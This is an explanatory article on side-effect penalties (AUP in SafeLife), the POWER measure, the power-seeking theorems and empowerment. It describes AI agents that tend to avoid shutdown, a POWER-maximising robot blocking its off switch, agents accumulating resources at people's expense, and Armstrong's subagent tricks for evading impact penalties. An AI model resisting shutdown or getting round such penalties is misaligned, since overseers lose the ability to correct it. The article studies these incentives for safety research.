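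Which of these happens is partly a matter of luck. An autoencoder works equally well if its single output has the opposite sign, because the second network can reverse it. A second auxiliary reward equal to minus the first would cover both cases, but copies of the first would not. (In practice the output depends on many patterns at once, so one reward may protect some of them much better than others.)

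The test of settings also gave some evidence about generalisation, because some agents trained on 16 or 32 levels and others on a new level in every run. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, but even the worst version of AUP caused fewer than PPO trained on the same number. With a single encoder output, the reward also fell as the number of levels grew, perhaps because one number cannot describe so many levels. With new levels every time, an encoder with 16 outputs appeared to reduce side effects substantially without reducing the reward. The best encoder may therefore depend on how varied the environment is.

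### Faster learning

The AUP agent's higher reward implies that PPO learned a suboptimal policy, because no penalty can improve the task reward of an agent that already has the best policy. On append-still-easy, PPO took about 2 million steps to reach its final level of reward. The AUP agent did not start training on the task until step 1.1 million, but it had caught up by step 2.5 million and was ahead by step 2.8 million.

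Turner's group suggests that the penalty may act as a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides an agent towards its task. Designers usually need to know the task to write one, so it would be surprising if an auxiliary reward learned without the task did the same job. Wainwright and Eckersley note that an agent in SafeLife loses its points again if the cells it has created die, so it has more to lose as it achieves more. A penalty for large changes may help by keeping the agent from ruining its own work. If this is why AUP learned faster, the benefit might not carry over to tasks where finished work stays finished.

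### Attempts to go further

The experiment showed that AUP can work with neural networks in a large environment, which some researchers had doubted. But it relied on conditions that are hard to meet outside a game. The agent spent 1.1 million steps moving at random and then pursuing an arbitrary goal before the penalty began. In a real house, it could break a lot in that time. Another reviewer made a similar point about the long random exploration and added that realistic environments may have no obvious do-nothing action. Scaling up took less engineering than Turner had expected, but he remained "somewhat pessimistic" about applying such penalties directly to AI with general human-level abilities.

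Few researchers have taken the method further in large environments, and there appears to be no published replication of the SafeLife result. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright, 2020) also used SafeLife, but trained a separate "safe" agent directly on the game's measure of side effects. A second agent then learned the task with a penalty for acting differently from the safe one. The safe agent remained useful on other tasks without retraining. However, it had learned from the side-effect measure itself, so the experiment does not test whether arbitrary goals can stand in for that measure.

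The closest follow-up is *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Navigation Environments*, a set of undated student slides by Saxena and Crowley. Their agent had to cross a SafeLife level full of green cells, and its auxiliary rewards came from a network with fixed random weights. The lowest side-effect score was 5.165 without auxiliary rewards, 2.861 with one, 2.806 with two, and 2 with either four or eight. This suggests that random goals can help and that several may be better than one. But the slides give only the best score for each version, which could come from a lucky run.

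Other studies returned to small environments. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* tested AUP against goals that the agent had not seen. The test required exact optimal values, and SafeLife was far too large to compute them. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) used uniformly random rewards on a 7-by-5 grid and penalised only losses. When an empty vat stood in the agent's way, the penalty raised the share of vats left unbroken from 4% to more than 99%.

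When a person was trapped in the vat, the same penalty reduced rescues from 99% to 0.3%. The ordinary agent had freed the person only because the vat blocked its path, and the penalised agent walked around the vat. Tong and colleagues restored the rescues by adding a second term that used the random goals to estimate what the trapped person could achieve. They describe their environment as not complex enough.

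Language-model agents now work in environments much larger than SafeLife, but *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects in evaluations, not in training. Overman and Bayati apply a penalty of the same form to such agents, using scores from separate evaluators instead of the values of auxiliary goals.

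## Average power over random rewards and the agent's own options

Turner and colleagues also use random goals to predict how an agent will usually behave when nobody knows its goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proves that, under certain conditions, the best plan for most goals keeps many options open, which in many environments means avoiding shutdown. So a designer who rewards a robot for keeping random goals attainable may also be rewarding it for staying on when someone wants to switch it off.

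### A measure of power

As a measure of an agent's control over its future, the average optimal value has two defects. It includes the reward of the state the agent is already in, which the agent can do nothing about, and it usually grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues correct both in a measure they call POWER:

$$\text{POWER}_F(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R \sim F}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right].$$

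Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the current reward, and the factor in front turns the remaining total into an average reward per step.

Let $F$ again give every state an independent reward between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent can only move to one state, which it can never leave. If that state has reward $r$, the agent collects $r\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ after the current step, and multiplying by the factor gives $r$. POWER is therefore the average of $r$, or 1/2. If the agent can choose among three such states, it picks the best one for each goal, so POWER is the average of the largest of three draws, or 3/4. In Alice's errand, Safe has a POWER of 2/3 and Broken has 1/2.

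These figures assume that the agent can find its best option. Turner and colleagues point out that a lottery player could in principle pick the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that the player has the power to win. They therefore define a second version of POWER, which uses only the policies an agent knows. Their example has five final states, two of which an agent can reach only by finding the right action among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that has found the three easy states has 3/4, and one that knows about all five has 5/6. A score based on optimal values gives all three agents 5/6, because it counts options that an agent may never discover.

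### Why most goals favour more options

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the argument behind the theorems with a simplified game of Pac-Man. Pac-Man can run into a ghost and die, or escape and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three outcomes have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders and a fruit has it in the other four, so escaping is the best plan for twice as many reward functions as dying. The same is true of any three different numbers.

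Turner and colleagues prove a general version for environments with a certain symmetry. It applies to two actions, $a$ and $b$, when swapping some pairs of states turns every future available after $b$ into one available after $a$. If a reward function makes $b$ the better action, swapping the rewards of the same pairs of states makes $a$ better. So among all rearrangements of any reward function, at least as many favour $a$ as favour $b$, which is what "most" means in the theorem.

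Real environments rarely have such an exact symmetry, because it requires the futures to match step by step. The condition is easier to meet for an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited time, since only the states where it ends up matter. Turner and colleagues show that, for any given state, most reward functions do not lead such an agent to settle there permanently. Being switched off is usually a single state that the agent cannot leave, so the agent tends to avoid it. Turner and colleagues note that a robot in a room with a vase will similarly tend not to break the vase immediately, because that would reduce the robot's options.

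An action that leads to higher POWER isn't always the best one for most goals. In one small environment, going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east to 2/3, for an agent with almost no discounting. North gives access to three outcomes, while north-east gives access to only two of them but gets there sooner. North-east is therefore better for two thirds of random goals, although an agent that maximised POWER would always go north.

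Turner and Tadepalli extended the theory to agents that do not act optimally. The extension requires that someone can redirect the agent's choices by changing its settings, such as the reward function used in training. Suppose every setting that makes the agent choose from a set of outcomes $A$ has $n$ different rearrangements that make it choose from $B$ instead. If these rearrangements don't overlap, at least $n$ times as many settings lead to $B$ as to $A$. An agent that always picks death, whatever its settings, does not meet the requirement.

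Turner and Tadepalli apply this to *Montezuma's Revenge*, a difficult Atari game in which a player explores a temple. The game has far more screens outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that can reach any of them will leave the room for most reward functions. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explored too poorly to leave the room under any reward function. They speculate that better algorithms will be easier to redirect by changing the reward function, in which case the tendency to keep options open would grow as agents become more capable.

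### Maximising the score or preserving it

Turner's dissertation presents the case for AUP alongside the proof that most goals favour avoiding deactivation. Both rely on the fact that a deactivated agent can achieve very little. A designer who uses random goals must therefore decide whether the agent should maximise the score or preserve it.

Suppose Alice is about to press her robot's off switch. While the robot is on, it can move to any of nine states, including "off", in one step and stay there, so its POWER is 9/10. Once it is off, its POWER is 1/2. The table shows the extra reward or penalty under three instructions. The baseline is doing nothing, and the comparison extends far enough ahead to include the shutdown.

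| Instruction | Alice presses the switch | The robot blocks the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise POWER | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Avoid losing POWER compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Avoid any change in POWER compared with doing nothing | 0 | −0.4 |

A robot that maximises POWER has a reason to block the switch even if it has no task. As in the Correction gridworld, penalising only losses would not stop a robot from blocking the switch, but AUP also penalises gains, which discourages blocking.

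### The agent keeps its options and people lose theirs

A robot may preserve its score exactly and still leave Alice with fewer options, as with the locked cupboard earlier. A commenter raised this with Turner when he presented the SafeLife results. An agent that protects its own ability to earn money, for example, has no reason to let anyone else earn any.

POWER can quantify the gap. Suppose Alice and her robot each have five tools, and each tool makes one outcome possible. With random goals, both have a POWER of 5/6. If the robot takes four of Alice's tools, its own POWER rises to 9/10 and hers falls to 1/2. She loses 0.33, but a penalty on the robot's gain is based on only 0.07, because extra options add little for an agent that already has several. If the robot destroys her four tools instead, its own POWER does not change, so there is no penalty.

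Turner agreed with the commenter and said that this was the reason for wanting an AI system to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it and shut it down. If the agent keeps its own options and freely lets people use them, he argued, the result should look like preserving people's options too. In the tool example, Alice could then tell the robot to use any of its nine tools for her. But the random-goal score does not make the robot obey her, so Turner's answer needs a second safeguard. It also cannot bring back the tools that the robot destroyed. (Other methods measure the human's ability directly.)

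Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that care about the distant future will tend to harm others by accumulating resources. They add that nobody yet understands formally when, or whether, seeking POWER has this effect.

### Subagents

Stuart Armstrong's workaround, in which an agent builds a second agent to escape the penalty, raises a different problem. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, he describes a robot that earns its reward by reaching a blue button. Its only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, and it gets a penalty if its ability to do so changes.

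The robot assembles a second robot from parts next to it. There is no penalty, because at every step it could still walk straight to the red button. It programs the second robot to do nothing for two turns and then act without restriction. Under the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with one step of inaction, switching on the second robot also has no penalty, because it cannot interfere during those two turns. The first robot then stands still forever. This matches the baseline, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the second robot does.

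The baseline of inaction since the start restricts the helper more. Suppose the shortest route to the blue button passes close to the red one. The first robot would get a penalty for walking there, because it could then reach the red button sooner. The helper can take this route on the first robot's behalf without a penalty, as long as the first robot cannot order the helper onto the red button. But if the helper were going to step on the red button itself, the first robot could collect the auxiliary reward just by waiting, which would count as a gain in ability. Armstrong describes this as a restriction on having the power to do something becoming a restriction on doing it.

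Penalties for losing ability are harder to evade. If the robot gives its own legs to an independent helper, it can no longer reach the red button and gets a penalty. It can avoid the penalty by building a helper that obeys its orders, but then it has not lost any power.

Armstrong argues that the underlying problem arises even without a second robot. The penalty is based on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can reduce it by restricting its own future actions. For example, a robot that locks its steering can walk straight past the red button without ever becoming able to turn towards it. A large set of random goals would make this harder, because the robot would have to keep its ability to achieve each one unchanged. Armstrong accepts that the constraints add up, but thinks a capable agent would also have many more ways to satisfy them.

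In 2020 Turner proposed replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task and penalising only gains in its ability to do that task. Building a powerful helper that pursues the task should then count as a gain. This version no longer uses random goals, and Armstrong found a way around it too. The agent can program the helper to hold the agent back for one turn if the helper is finished on time, and to start work at once if the helper is finished a turn late. Continuing to build then has the same expected reward as pausing for a turn, so the agent isn't penalised for continuing. Turner basically agreed that the fundamental problem was an agent's power to restrict its own future actions.

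### A fixed rank among other safety values

If an attainable-utility penalty cannot ensure obedience, a designer can add a separate term for obedience and give it more weight. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes five terms in a fixed order of priority:

| Rank | Term | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | Waiting for a person's approval |
| 2 | Switch access | Leaving the chance that the off switch works unchanged |
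| 3 | Truthfulness | Sending only true messages |
| 4 | Low impact | Leaving a set of auxiliary utilities unchanged |
| 5 | Task | Doing the job well |

The fourth term adapts AUP to an assistant that cannot observe everything. It compares the auxiliary utilities the assistant expects under its beliefs before and after an action, and averages the absolute differences. The simplest version does not calculate optimal values, so the designer has to build future abilities into the auxiliary utilities. One of Nayebi's examples is a utility of 1 in states where the off switch would work and 0 elsewhere.

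The assistant maximises a weighted sum, with weights $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \dots > \alpha_5$. Suppose the task score lies between $-B$ and $B$, and the designer wants to rule out any action that changes the auxiliary utilities by an average of at least $c$. The largest possible gain on the task is $2B$, so the weights must satisfy

$$\alpha_4\, c > 2B\,\alpha_5.$$

The required weight can be large. In the earlier example with eleven options, losing the medicine reduced the average value over random goals by 1/132. To rule out a change that small when $B = 1$, the low-impact term would need more than 264 times the weight of the task.

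Nayebi proves that under these conditions, in a game with one decision, the best policy is to ask for approval, leave the switch working, tell the truth and keep the impact term at zero. The proof holds whichever auxiliary utilities the designer picks, so it guarantees a good score on the impact term but not that the term covers what people need. A further result, that people benefit on average, assumes that they switch the assistant off whenever they expect its action to be worse than shutdown.

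To handle subagents in longer tasks, Nayebi requires every new agent that the assistant starts to inherit the same five terms. The model has a specific action for starting an agent. Armstrong had warned that it is hard to say in advance what counts as a subagent, since even a boulder pushed in the right direction can do a job for the agent. An assistant could therefore avoid the rule by creating a helper in a way that the designer did not classify as starting an agent.

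The guarantee for longer tasks also has a very restrictive condition: the safety margin of the low-impact term, which is at most $\alpha_4$, must exceed $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of the weights (with the task weight multiplied by $B$). The top four weights add up to more than $4\alpha_4$, so $8\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ must be less than 1, which means $\gamma$ must be below 1/9. The bound on the probability of failure then contains a factor that grows more than ninefold with each extra round and exceeds 400 million after ten rounds. Unless the learned terms and the planning are almost perfect, the bound is useless for all but short tasks.

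### Random goals and trained systems

The power-seeking theorems count every rearrangement of a reward function equally, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people usually try to specify good ones. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has questioned how much random desires can show. According to *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), Gallow finds that they produce only biases, including one towards choices that leave more choices later. He does not find a bias towards survival, and would give no better than even odds that an agent with random desires makes choices that promote its own survival.

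In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to connect the theorems to trained agents. Many possible goals fit the rewards an agent received in training and differ only in new situations. Suppose one of these goals makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation. Swapping its reward for being off with its reward for a state the agent can revisit indefinitely produces another goal that fits the training equally well but favours staying on. If there are several such states, each provides a different swap, so most goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown.

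This argument assumes that the agent learns a goal, that the goal is drawn at random from all those that fit, and that the new situation leads to none of the states seen in training. It also requires $\gamma$ to be close to 1. Clark notes that the result is analytic, not experimental.

Turner objected that real training does not seem to pick goals at random. He pointed to a network that had learned to guide a mouse through mazes in which the cheese was always near the top right corner. When researchers moved the cheese, the network sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. Most goals that fit the training would favour neither, because they can assign any rewards to the new mazes. Krakovna replied that she was trying to predict only the tendency to avoid shutdown, not behaviour in general. She expected a system with several learned motivations to have that tendency too.

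By then Turner had become much more critical of his own results. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about the theorems, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He mainly objected that the post gave an unrealistic picture of reward functions. In training, rewards adjust a network's behaviour, but the network need not end up trying to maximise them. He still thought it reasonably likely that AI systems would seek power, but no longer considered these theorems a good reason to expect it.

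That criticism matters less for a designer who deliberately calculates a score from random goals, since the calculation does not depend on the goals that trained networks acquire. A planning program that maximises POWER will block the off switch in Alice's example whether or not ordinary training produces systems that would. But if the designer uses the score as a training reward, Turner's point applies again, and the trained network may not maximise or preserve the score in new situations.

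## Empowerment and what it guarantees under random rewards

A designer can also measure an agent's options without sampling any goals. Empowerment is an information measure of how much an agent's choices can determine the future state. It comes from research on artificial life, where Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted one quantity that could guide any organism, whatever its body or surroundings. They observed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as status does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. They also cited the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players began to value mobility, the number of moves open to them. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), they described empowerment as the options available and visible to an organism.

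Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Daniel Polani applied empowerment to AI. They conjectured that it would give an AI system a motive that depends on no particular task but helps with many. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this conjecture for random rewards, but also proved that it fails for other rewards, some of which look more like the goals people have.

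### Options measured in bits

The number of actions open to an agent is a poor measure of its options, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat the agent's actions as a message and the later state as the signal that arrives. The mutual information between the two is

$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A).$$

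Here $H(S')$ is an observer's uncertainty about the later state, and $H(S' \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the agent's actions. Empowerment over $n$ steps is the largest mutual information the agent could produce:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n \mid S_0 = s).$$

The maximum is over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose a sequence of $n$ actions. Information theorists call this maximum a channel capacity.

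In a deterministic world, the actions determine the outcome, so $H(S' \mid A)$ is zero. If the agent can reach $N$ states, $H(S')$ is at most $\log_2 N$. The agent attains this maximum by picking one action sequence for each reachable state and choosing among them with equal probability. Its empowerment is therefore $\log_2 N$, so an agent that can reach eight states has 3 bits of empowerment.

Random outcomes lower empowerment. In Alice's errand, suppose the robot looks one step ahead. From Broken it can reach only one state, so its empowerment is 0 bits. From Safe it can reach two, so its empowerment is 1 bit. From Hall it can reach all three, but walking around the vase works only half the time, so its empowerment is 1.17 bits instead of the $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits it would be if walking around always worked.

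To produce those 1.17 bits, the robot would have to walk straight into the vase four times in nine, but these probabilities are used only to calculate Hall's empowerment. An agent driven by empowerment looks for states where empowerment is high. It does not follow the action probabilities that define empowerment, as Salge, Glackin and Polani point out in *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013). Alice's robot would therefore leave the vase alone, but it would also stay in Hall forever and never fetch the book.

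### Compared with the average over random goals

Empowerment and the average over uniform random goals both rise with the number of reachable states, but the average soon levels off, while empowerment rises by one bit each time the number of states doubles.

In the earlier room of objects that the robot can break but not repair, breaking one of 20 objects lowered the average value of a random goal by about a millionth. But breaking an object halves the number of reachable states, so it lowers empowerment by exactly one bit, whether the room contains two objects or 20. Empowerment therefore stays sensitive to such losses in a large world, unlike independent random rewards.

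Empowerment depends just as much on how the designer describes the room. In the earlier example with a dial and a vase, jamming the dial at one of its 100 positions reduces empowerment by 6.6 bits, and breaking the vase reduces it by one bit. If the description has a thousand arrangements of broken pieces, and the robot can move freely between them, breaking the vase reduces empowerment by only 0.0014 bits.

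Klyubin and colleagues used the agent's sensor readings in place of the full state, so empowerment also depends on what the sensors can detect. If a robot's camera readings are the same for a cracked vase and an intact one, cracking the vase does not reduce the robot's empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues also accepted that the measure ignores usefulness. An animal that lives in total darkness and can produce a flash that its own eyes detect has more empowerment than one that cannot, even if the flash is of no use to it.

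### A replacement for the vase

In both their papers, Krakovna and colleagues considered using empowerment to prevent side effects and objected that it ignores which states remain reachable. Suppose a robot smashes Alice's vase and replaces it with a jug of the same size. The robot can put the jug in ten places, as it could the vase. Its empowerment is unchanged, so a penalty for losing empowerment would be zero. As in the two-vase example, both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation would register the loss.

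Maximising empowerment, instead of penalising its loss, would give the robot a reason to avoid irreversible damage, but also a reason to interfere. In the reduced sushi example, a robot that holds on to the dish can still reach two states, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Once the person has eaten, its empowerment is zero. Krakovna and colleagues wrote that it was unclear to them how to define an empowerment-based measure without this incentive to interfere.

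*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023), a short paper from a research hackathon, makes two further objections to counting reachable states. One is close to Sen's objection that counting ignores how good the options are. In the paper's example, a variant of Sokoban, a helper can push a box into a large room or a corridor. A person could then move the box to eight places in the room, or to two or three in the corridor, but all the places where the person needs the box are in the corridor.

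The other objection is that an agent may be able to reach a state without being able to aim for it. Somebody who turns a Rubik's cube at random could in principle arrive at any arrangement. Likewise, small pushes to three stars orbiting one another could lead to a huge number of distant futures, but nobody could say which push leads to which. Empowerment is still high because the system is deterministic. The paper proposes instead averaging what people could achieve over a distribution of goals they might come to have, which leads back to Arrow's formula and the problem of choosing the probabilities.

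### Potential and effective empowerment

Klyubin's definition concerns what an agent could do, which Ji and colleagues call potential empowerment. Effective empowerment is the information that an agent's actual behaviour produces. In their example, a hiker at a mountain summit where many trails begin has high potential empowerment. Hikers who set off down different trails turn those options into effective empowerment.

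Ji and colleagues replace fixed action sequences with skills, which are policies that can react to what happens along the way. The later state $S_+$ is the agent's state at a random stopping time, where the chance of stopping at each step is $1-\gamma$. For a skill $Z$, effective empowerment is $I(Z;S_+ \mid s_0)$, and potential empowerment is the largest value that any set of skills could give.

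One result relates empowerment to time saved. Suppose an agent stands in a hallway with eight rooms and has one skill for reaching each. It needs eight attempts on average to reach a given room if it picks a skill at random each time, but only one if it commits to the right skill. The agent's empowerment is the difference between the base-2 logarithms of 8 and 1, which is 3 bits.

Potential empowerment also equals the smallest worst-case error that an observer who doesn't know the agent's plan can achieve when forecasting where the agent will end up. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a forecast is from the true probabilities, measures this error. An agent is therefore highly empowered when nobody can forecast its future well without knowing its plan.

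In their small grid experiments, the states with high empowerment were those with good access to the rest of the world. In an open room, empowerment was highest at the centre. In a room divided by a wall, it was highest at the opening in the wall when the researchers looked far enough ahead. In a third grid, an agent needed a key to enter some areas, and the agent that maximised potential empowerment fetched the key before going to the centre. A household robot with the same objective might collect Alice's keys and wait in doorways.

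### The theorem

To connect empowerment with goals, Ji and colleagues consider an agent that has a set of skills and learns its goal late. Somebody draws a reward function at random, and the agent sees it and picks the skill with the highest expected reward. Each state's reward comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a variance equal to the number of states, $|\mathcal{S}|$. (They also allow unequal variances.) This distribution favours no state. The agent's average reward is

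$$J(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\max_z \mathbb{E}\left[r(S_+) \mid s_0, z\right]\right],$$

and the theorem puts a floor under it:

$$J(s_0) \ge \frac{I(Z;S_+ \mid s_0)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c = \max_{x>0} \frac{\ln(1+x)}{\sqrt{x}} \approx 0.8.$$

The information $I$ is measured in nats, which use the natural logarithm, so one bit is 0.69 nats. With the best possible set of skills, $I$ is the potential empowerment of $s_0$.

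If the agent had to pick a skill before seeing the reward, its expected return would be 0, so $J$ is the value of learning the goal before choosing. The best of a few skills cannot do better than the best of all policies, so $J$ is at most $1-\gamma$ times the average optimal value. The theorem therefore also gives a lower bound on the random-goal score for goals of this kind.

The proof has two steps. Take any skill $z$. Once the agent has seen the reward, its best skill is at least as good as $z$ and at least as good as an average of all its skills. It therefore gets at least the larger of those two returns. The larger of two numbers $x$ and $y$ is

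$$\max(x,y) = \frac{x+y}{2} + \frac{|x-y|}{2}.$$

Both returns average 0 across the random rewards, so only the second term matters. The difference between the returns follows a normal distribution, and its standard deviation $d_z$ depends on how far the skill's probabilities $p_z$ are from the average probabilities $\bar p$:

$$d_z^2 = |\mathcal{S}| \sum_s \left(p_z(s) - \bar p(s)\right)^2.$$

A normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation $d$ has an average absolute value of $d\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Half of that is $d/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so $J \ge d_z/\sqrt{2\pi}$ for every skill $z$. Therefore, $J$ is also at least the root mean square of the $d_z$ divided by $\sqrt{2\pi}$.

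The other step shows that skills that carry a lot of information must have large $d_z$. Known inequalities bound the information by a logarithm of squared differences between probabilities, and $\ln(1+x) \le c\sqrt{x}$ turns the logarithm into a square root. Ji and colleagues then average over the later states to obtain $I \le c\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[d_z^2]}$. Combining the two steps gives the theorem.

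The theorem is easy to check by hand in a world with two states and two skills, where each skill always leads to its own state. The later state identifies the skill, so $I = \ln 2 = 0.69$, and the theorem guarantees an average reward of at least $0.69/(0.8 \times 2.51)$, or about 0.35. The actual value is the average of the larger of two normal draws with variance 2, which is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. Most of the gap comes from the first step, which compares each skill with the average of the two instead of with the other skill, and so gives a floor of 0.40.

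### How strong the guarantee is

Ji and colleagues found that the guarantee is closest to the true value when an agent has strong control over a few outcomes, and gets looser as the number of outcomes grows. The scaling of the rewards partly hides this, because their variance increases with the number of states, so a reward of 2 means less in a large world than in a small one. The next table removes that effect by dividing by the standard deviation of a single state's reward. In each row, the agent has one perfectly reliable skill for every state.

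| States | Guaranteed average reward | Actual average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 2.51 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.007 | 4.9 |

The agent does better as its options grow, but the guarantee peaks at seven or eight states and then shrinks towards zero as the number of states increases. No agent can have more information than $\ln|\mathcal{S}|$, so with evenly scaled rewards the theorem guarantees at most about 0.37 standard deviations. The guarantee would be close to zero in a SafeLife level.

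The unusual scaling is meant to keep the result from depending on how finely the designer divides the states. Suppose the designer splits every state into two, and each skill spends half as much time in each part as it did in the whole. The skill's reward is then an average over more independent draws, which would normally reduce its spread, but the larger variance of each draw exactly offsets this. The correction works only if the designer splits every state into the same number of parts or adjusts the variances by hand.

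### When more information means less benefit

The theorem gives only a lower bound, so a state with more empowerment may leave the agent worse prepared for a random goal. Ji and colleagues compare an agent that has two perfectly reliable skills with one that has three less reliable skills. Each of the three reaches its own target with probability 23/30 (about 77%) and otherwise reaches one of the other two targets.

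They find that the pair carries more information but the trio earns more. However, their rewards have a variance of 2 for the pair and 3 for the trio, because the two cases have different numbers of target states. An agent choosing between two places to wait in a single world would face the same reward distribution in both. The last column shows the result for that case, with a standard deviation of 1.

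| Skills | Information (nats) | Average reward, as scaled by Ji and colleagues | Average reward, same distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, 100% reliable | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Three, 77% reliable | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Three, 80% reliable | 0.46 | 1.03 | 0.59 |

With the same distribution, the original trio earns slightly less reward than the pair, so this example does not quite work for a single world. It does work if the three skills are 80% reliable, because they then earn more than the pair while carrying a third less information. The claim therefore holds, and an agent that maximises empowerment would sometimes choose the wrong place to wait.

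This is because unreliability affects information and reward differently. If a skill misses its target one time in five, the skill is much harder to infer from the outcome, but the agent still gets most of the reward it would get if the skill never missed.

### Smooth rewards and uneven ones

The theorem assumes that the rewards of any two states are independent, however similar the states are. People's goals are rarely like that. If Alice wants the vase on the shelf, she probably doesn't care whether it is a tenth of a millimetre further left.

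Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment can then be worthless. Suppose a robot can put the vase in any of 1,000 positions within a millimetre of one point, and $\gamma = 0.9$. If it can place the vase exactly, the skills carry $0.9 \times \ln 1000 = 6.2$ nats. But if the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, the best and worst positions differ by less than 0.002. The designer can keep adding positions inside this circle, and in a continuous space the information becomes infinite while the benefit stays as small. Shrinking the circle brings the benefit arbitrarily close to zero.

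In practice, imprecise movements and sensors would keep the information finite, and Ji and colleagues mention earlier work that addresses the infinite values. But the distinctions would still not matter to Alice. A robot with steadier movements and a better camera would have more empowerment, but mostly over differences she would never notice.

The remaining limit applies when rewards vary more in some respects than in others. Suppose a robot can set a radio dial to any of 1,000 positions but cannot affect the vase, and Alice's possible goals concern only the vase. The robot's skills carry as much information as in the last example, but none of them helps Alice. Ji and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any amount of information, even if the total variance of the rewards stays fixed.

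They also show what happens to the guarantee between these extremes. Let $\Sigma$ be the matrix that describes how the scaled rewards vary together. Its smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$, is the variance in the direction in which the rewards vary least. The floor becomes

$$J(s_0) \ge \sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}\;\frac{I(Z;S_+ \mid s_0)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

This condition is very hard to meet. If Alice would be indifferent between even two states under every goal she might have, the smallest eigenvalue is zero, and so is the lower bound. Any realistic description of a house contains millions of such pairs. The robot's options may still be useful to her, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

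A designer could fix this by merging states that people never distinguish and giving more variance to the differences they care about. But that requires knowing about people's goals, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

### A ceiling on what an agent can attain

Low empowerment is more informative than high empowerment. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) compare empowerment with a measure based on the probability that a person would attain each goal on a list if they pursued it. They prove that a person who could reliably attain many different goals must have high empowerment, so low empowerment rules out that ability. For example, someone who is sure to attain whichever of eight mutually exclusive goals they pursue must have at least 3 bits of empowerment.

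The reverse is false, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show by constructing cases where a person has arbitrarily high empowerment over details that matter to none of their goals. They place a third measure between the two, which is how much an observer could learn about the person's goal from what happens. This measure can also be high when the person attains nothing. For example, if somebody rewires a set of switches so that each works the wrong appliance, an observer who knows the wiring can still tell what the person wanted, even though the person never gets it.

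In simulations of random one-step environments, the measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. Those environments were designed to exclude both the irrelevant dial and the crossed wires described above. A designer who uses empowerment as an easy substitute for a list of goals may therefore often pick a different state than they would have picked using the list, even when neither failure is present.

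### Testing the idea on language-model agents

These results don't show how closely empowerment follows performance in the environments where AI agents work. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) tested this with language models that played text games, browsed websites and used customer-service tools. They measured effective empowerment, which is how much information each of the agent's actions carries about a later state, averaged over the states the agent visited.

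Counting states is impossible in such environments, because a web page can take endless forms and many sentences can describe the same situation. Song and colleagues therefore trained a program called EELMA to match later observations to moments of a run. It does this once using only the current observation and once using both the observation and the agent's action. The improvement in matching from knowing the action gives an estimate of effective empowerment.

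The estimates were first checked in two games where the true values could be calculated: a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three rods. The estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. When another model rephrased the descriptions, the program's errors stayed smaller than those of simple counting. But an appendix reports that rephrasing lowered the average estimate for the Tower of Hanoi to 0.025 bits, compared with a true value of 0.295.

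The comparison with performance depends on which goals the researchers averaged over. In the games, they drew each goal at random from the free squares in the grid or the 81 arrangements of the disks. In the web and tool environments, they used tasks written by the makers of two benchmarks, such as finding the price range of a printer in an online shop. They added tasks written by a language model to train the estimator, but left these out of the performance scores. Performance was the average discounted reward, so an agent scored lower on tasks that took it more steps.

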